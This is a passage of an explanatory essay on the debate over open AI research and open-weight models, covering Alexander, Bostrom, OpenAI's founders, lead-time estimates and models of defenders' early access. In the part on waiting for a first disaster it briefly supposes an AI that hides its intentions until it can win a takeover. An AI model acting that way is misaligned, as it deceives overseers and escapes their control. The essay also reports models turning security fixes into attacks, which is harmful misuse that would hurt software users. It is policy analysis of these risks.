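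If Altman was right, releasing an older model could leave fewer developers in the race while OpenAI kept its best work private. That would ease Alexander's worry about racing but concentrate power further. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) likewise warn that technology giants can use openness to entrench themselves. But Altman was only predicting how investors and competitors would react, and a free model also gives newcomers something to build on.

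### Does openness spread power?

Bostrom argues that the answer depends on whether hardware or software is the bottleneck. If everyone has the same algorithms, computing power determines who leads. This favours existing governments and wealthy companies, but a small group is unlikely to own most of the world's computing power.

If hardware is plentiful and only an idea is missing, openness makes it more likely that a small group gains control of the future. Bostrom gives a simple model in which a developer must find several key ideas. If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea in the time available, a group of ten such researchers has a 65% chance. If nobody publishes and the AI needs five ideas, the group is nearly 12,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If others have already published four, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to find the last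 one. Openness therefore reduces the advantage of large organisations in this case, but it also means that almost anyone could win.

### Is one owner the lesser danger?

Alexander's comparison with Windows depends partly on how easily software spreads. He notes that pirates copy each new version and that volunteers wrote Linux, a free alternative. But Microsoft had to put Windows on its customers' computers, where people could copy it. The owner of an advanced AI can keep it in a data centre and sell only its answers, or sell nothing and use it privately. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) describes a possible "digital feudalism" in which users cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they depend on. By 2026, Alexander himself had some sympathy for user ownership.

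He also expects governments to intervene well before a company can overpower them, perhaps when it is a quarter as powerful as they are. Hibbard replied that AI is so complex that the industry could easily capture its regulators. He was most afraid of systems that persuade people during ordinary conversation, because their owner could then shape the public opinion that is supposed to restrain governments. If the single owner is a government, nobody is left to break up the monopoly.

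Alexander's last example is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. He says that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the country mostly failed to press its advantage and let the Soviet Union steal the designs, and "things are pretty okay". But that theft ended the monopoly after four years, so most of the record he cites comes from a world with several nuclear powers, and it supports Musk and Altman at least as well as it supports him. A commenter called Hackworth also replied that the world had escaped nuclear war by luck more than once.

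Nuclear weapons are also a poor guide to what a sole owner of AI could do. A ruler with nuclear weapons still needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Advanced AI could do their work. If it also kept rivals from ever catching up, a bad ruler might never lose power, which would be much worse than America's brief nuclear monopoly.

Hibbard asked how we know that Dr. Good is good. His reply to Alexander cites Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to hide what its emissions software really did. Secrecy can protect a dishonest developer, but inspectors with access to the code could have caught Volkswagen without publishing it. The reply is probably the "response" that Krakovna (2016), *Clopen AI*, links to. According to Hibbard (2016), *Getting the word out about the petition*, he posted "a response" the day after Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, objected in his discussion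 group to open-sourcing advanced AI, and his article has that date.

Ben Goertzel, who co-founded the open-source AI project OpenCog, adds in *Transparent AGI* (2016) that openness affects what people build. He expects a diverse community to produce a more robust and beneficial system than a company or army with narrow goals. He also doubts that a large company could keep a complex design secret through years of staff turnover. He concedes that secrecy makes more sense if one simple trick is enough to build powerful AI and the people who know it are trustworthy. His argument works best if progress is gradual, and he offers little evidence for his strong suspicion that openness improves the result.

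Bostrom treats all this as the "political problem" of how to get the people or institutions that AI empowers to use it for the common good. Solving the control problem would not solve this one, and could make it worse by giving a tyrant an obedient AI. Bostrom accepts that openness makes monopoly by a small group less likely, but he thinks its political effects probably increase existential risk because it also makes a "singleton" less likely. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which could be a tyranny but could also represent everyone.

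### Would many AIs restrain one another?

Bostrom wants that coordination because good intentions may not be enough when attack is easier than defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer a microbe that devastates the natural environment, and protection cost far more, each additional person with the technology would add a possible attacker, and a well-meaning majority could do little about it. This is a serious problem for Altman's reply to Levy.

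Bostrom also doubts that AIs would restrain one another on our behalf. Competition among humans did not protect the other hominid species. AIs built from the same published code might share the same flaw, and a balance of power among them might not last.

An incident in July 2026 gives Altman's view some support. *Openness as Antidote*, from the Columbia Institute of Global Politics, reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could not bring an intrusion under control with closed models from leading American laboratories. A Chinese open-weight model helped the company analyse and contain it. Access to another developer's AI was useful here, but people were still directing that AI, and Bostrom's doubts are about AIs that no longer need to take instructions from people.

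## What "open" means: research, benefits and model weights

In 2015, OpenAI's founders used "open" to mean sharing both research and the benefits of AI. People now mostly use the word for models whose weights anyone can download. A developer can do any of these without the others, and Alexander's objection is much stronger against some of them than against others.

### What the founders said in January 2016

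On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's post and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) prints the exchange, which comes from the records of Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a mainly commercial company.

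Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever, who summarised the post as saying that if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe one. Sutskever did not dispute this, and thought it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For now he favoured sharing everything, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" 59 minutes after Hassabis had written.

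The exchange is good evidence that Sutskever accepted Alexander's conditional reasoning, and that Musk knew within weeks of the launch that his research director expected to share less. But Sutskever did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was, or how OpenAI would know when to start sharing less. Musk's one-word reply could refer to the summary, the plan or both. He copied in Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, but the thread has no reply from either, and no answer to Hassabis.

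Alexander's post probably didn't give them the idea. Altman had already told Musk in a June 2015 email that they would keep discussing which work to open-source and which not to.

When Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange to show that Musk had understood its mission did not require open-sourcing human-level AI. The main text of its statement ends the quotation just before the clause about recruitment. That clause makes early openness look more like a way to hire researchers than a principle.

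The trial did not settle what OpenAI had promised. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the jury took only two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims without ruling on their merits.

OpenAI's staff were also fairly candid in public. Karpathy said in December 2015 that they were not obliged to share everything. In a Reddit Q&A in January 2016, which Futurism excerpted, Sutskever again said that "Open" meant wanting everyone to benefit. He said OpenAI would be "extremely thoughtful" about how to distribute any discovery that made it easy to build something malicious. Brockman called everything except the mission a "tactic" and promised to put safety first if it conflicted irreconcilably with openness. He also promised to be transparent about any change of approach,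 unless that seemed unsafe.

Still, Sutskever's public statement was milder than his email. On Reddit, he described holding back as a response to a particular dangerous discovery, while in the email he expected it to happen as AI advanced. A researcher who joined OpenAI for its openness would have cared about that difference.

### Separating the kinds of openness

In August 2016, Krakovna proposed deciding separately whether to release papers, data and different parts of the code. She considered papers and data fairly safe to share, because it is hard to rebuild a working program from them. She thought releasing all the code needed to run a human-level AI would be "extremely unsafe", since anyone with enough computing power could run it. But she would publish the objective function, which specifies what the AI tries to achieve, and withhold the code for achieving it. Outsiders could then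 check whose values the AI served, but they couldn't build it.

This works only if people can read the objective. On Reddit, Sutskever had already described a robot whose reward function is itself a large neural network, and said it might be hard to predict what such a robot would want. Publishing that network would tell the public little. Krakovna's proposal also has no category for weights, which are neither papers nor source code. They are the finished product, and releasing them creates a different set of risks:

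| | What outsiders get | What a rival can build with it | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published research** | Methods, algorithms and code | A similar or better model, given enough hardware and data | No |
| **Shared benefits** | Use of a service, or what it produces | Little directly, though its answers can help train another model | Yes |
| **Downloadable weights** | The trained model | Adapted versions, but not easily the next generation | No |

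Sharing only the benefits avoids most of Alexander's objection. In its 2024 statement, OpenAI cited a free service with hundreds of millions of users, none of whom receives plans that Dr. Amoral could use. But in 2015 Altman defended openness by saying that many AIs would keep a single powerful one in check. People who only use one company's AI can't provide that check, because the company can change the service or cut them off. By interpreting "open" as shared benefits, OpenAI gave up the part of its plan that was supposed to prevent concentration of power.

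### OpenAI's later releases

OpenAI became less open in stages. In 2019 it announced GPT-2, an early language model, but withheld the weights of the largest version for 264 days (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition as well as safety.

In early 2025, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights and publishing some research. Altman replied, "Yes, we are discussing," and said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", though not all his colleagues agreed and it wasn't the top priority (Willison, 2025). Vice's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They've 'Been on the Wrong Side'* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's app store. In the same session, Altman conceded that OpenAI would have a smaller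 lead than before. He did not say what had been wrong with the safety argument for withholding weights and research.

That August, OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, the smaller of which needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. According to Commey, OpenAI first tested how the models behaved after adversarial retraining. OpenAI was sharing models again, but that was only half of what the Reddit user had asked for. Other developers also tend to release weights without full details of how the models were trained. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the training data that the open-source definition requires. But *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several research groups that publish data and code as well as weights.

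### Alexander changes his mind about weights

Alexander returned to the question in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. The post must date from August 2026, because he says an industry letter of 24 July came out "last month". He now calls himself neutral. He doubts that open weights can last, but he wouldn't spend political effort on a ban.

In a closing footnote, Alexander explains that in 2015 he and others "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who had them could become a frontier laboratory. He says someone who downloads a model's weights today can use the model but "not improve upon it".

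The old argument was less naive than this makes it sound. The careless developer in the 2015 essay already had a supercomputer, Sutskever's summary mentioned hardware, and Hibbard pointed out a few months later that only a few institutions would have enough of it. But people underestimated how much of the work lies in training, which requires data, chips and experience that a published algorithm doesn't supply.

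The claim that downloaders cannot improve a model is also too strong, since Alexander says in the same post that anyone can retrain an open model to hack. He presumably means that downloaders cannot push the frontier forward, which is generally true today. This becomes less true as models learn to do AI research, because people can then use a model to build a better one. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) mentions that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, designed a chip to run a tiny model built on its own architecture. A well-funded Dr. Amoral could repeat this, but a hobbyist couldn't easily do so, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3.

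A full set of published papers and code might include the methods for producing a model's successor, which someone who only downloads the model doesn't get. Alexander's footnote therefore gives a reason to worry less about open-weight models, but not much reason to think that OpenAI should have kept publishing everything.

### Waiting for the first disaster

Alexander gives two reasons why open weights add little to the danger of an AI takeover. First, nobody currently knows how to align AI, so hobbyists are not undermining a solution that the big companies already have. Second, if the companies do learn to control their models, those models will be about six months ahead of the best open ones. The companies can use those months to warn people and prepare, and their stronger AIs can help with defence afterwards.

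Alexander worries more about people misusing AI, but he thinks bans on open weights can wait for what he calls the "first foreshock". In his view, governments rarely make sacrifices to prevent a disaster but react strongly once a small one has happened. He would press for early action only where the first disaster would come too late for governments to respond. He includes an AI takeover, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks action on hacking can wait, because the government would step in long before the internet collapsed.

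A smaller hacking disaster could plausibly precede a larger one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the harmful hacking and biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

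Alexander doesn't mention that a ban cannot recall weights that have already been released. After a first disaster, the model that caused it would stay in circulation, and a government could only try to stop stronger ones. It would have little power over foreign developers, who currently make the best open models. His plan works if the first disaster is small, if the model behind it can't do much worse, and if other countries cooperate.

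Biological attacks are the harder case for him. He argues that AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that an anthrax mailing that killed two people would be enough to bring a ban. But he acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is progressing so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between those two points.

Alexander's hope depends on AI-assisted attempts becoming more frequent, as he expects they will. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times takes about nine doublings. If each took 3.6 months, the doubling time METR reports for the length of tasks AI can complete, the interval would last about 2.7 years. Nobody knows whether biological danger grows at that pace, but if it did, the chance of no warning would be about 7% with an average of one attempt a year and 58% with one every five years.

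He accepts these risks partly because he sympathises with supporters of open weights. He writes that only open weights let an AI truly belong to its user, and that they could determine whether people enter the future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

### How long the lead is

Six months is a reasonable estimate of the lead in hacking but a generous one for AI in general. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, but six to seven months in cybersecurity that October. The UK's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months in the same field, down from six to ten through most of 2025, as it reports in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

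The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Scores on public tests may therefore make open models look closer than they are.

A lead of 93 days is too short for the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example, while the lead that Epoch AI measured in cybersecurity would just about be enough. Alexander assumes the closed models are already safe and wants to use the lead for warning and preparation instead. But he also says that preparing for a takeover could take years of alignment research, which is far longer than any estimate of the lead.

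A lead still matters a great deal to Alexander. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a later post by Alexander. In that post, Alexander wants to keep open the option for careful companies to build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then work on its safety and release it at the last possible moment. This is essentially Dr. Good's strategy from 2015. Buterin thinks it is equivalent to an openly domineering race for power, because both assume that "we are the good guys".

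### Whom withholding delays

Whether a lead protects anyone depends on who gets access during it. Commey models this by supposing that outsiders who can't have a model will eventually get an equivalent, by building, stealing or buying one. If a group does so at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is

e^(−λ*t*).

This is also how much a release adds to the group's expected capability at that point, if having the model counts as 1. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, release adds 0.39 to the attackers and 0.50 to the defenders, so withholding the model has held back the defenders more. But petty criminals with no other way to get the model gain almost 1.

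Commey then compares four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with built-in safeguards do best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and almost unrestricted weights in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change considerably with the range of assumptions. The comparison shows that safeguards may be worth having even if experts can remove them, because they deter casual misuse.

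In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues make a stronger case for giving defenders early access. In their model, an attacker has to find a software flaw and write an attack, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides the same better AI model makes attacks more frequent and barely helps the defender.

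Their figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic let selected companies use early, show why. If both sides have the model, the attacker needs on average about 7 weeks to prepare an attack on a given flaw, and the defender needs about 10 to ship a fix. If the attacker has only the previous model, preparation takes nearly 12 weeks and the defender usually ships first. The best head start for defenders is 168 days. A panel of AI personas, all running on GPT-5.1, supplied the success rates behind these numbers, so the ordering is more believable than the exact length of the head start.

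A head start of 168 days fits within Epoch AI's estimate of the lead in cybersecurity but not within Raschka's 93 days. It also assumes that attackers find no other route to the new capability, which Commey allows for. In Commey's model, the chance that the chosen defenders finish before attackers get a substitute or the model becomes public is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the defenders' rate of deployment, λ the attackers' rate of finding a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years. With Commey's illustrative values (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), 168 days gives a 58% chance. Early access is worth much more if defenders can move quickly than if developers simply wait longer.

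### The dispute in 2026

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter that prompted Alexander's post, had 235 corporate signatories, and Willison says OpenAI later joined them. The signatories argue that closed models can also fail or be hacked, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They also defend distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated banning open weights, but warned that models could be misused for attacks and that authoritarian governments could overtake the United States. He called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

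Commercial interests are involved throughout this debate, as Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Neither side is a neutral judge of the risks, though that doesn't make either wrong.

According to Astral Codex Ten, parts of the Trump administration leaned against open weights because of concern about China, but did not ask for a full ban. Mozilla says that by September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

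A narrower rule, such as one that kept Chinese models out of government work, might reduce American dependence on Chinese developers, but it would do little to lessen the danger Alexander described in 2015, because a careless developer could still download the same models.
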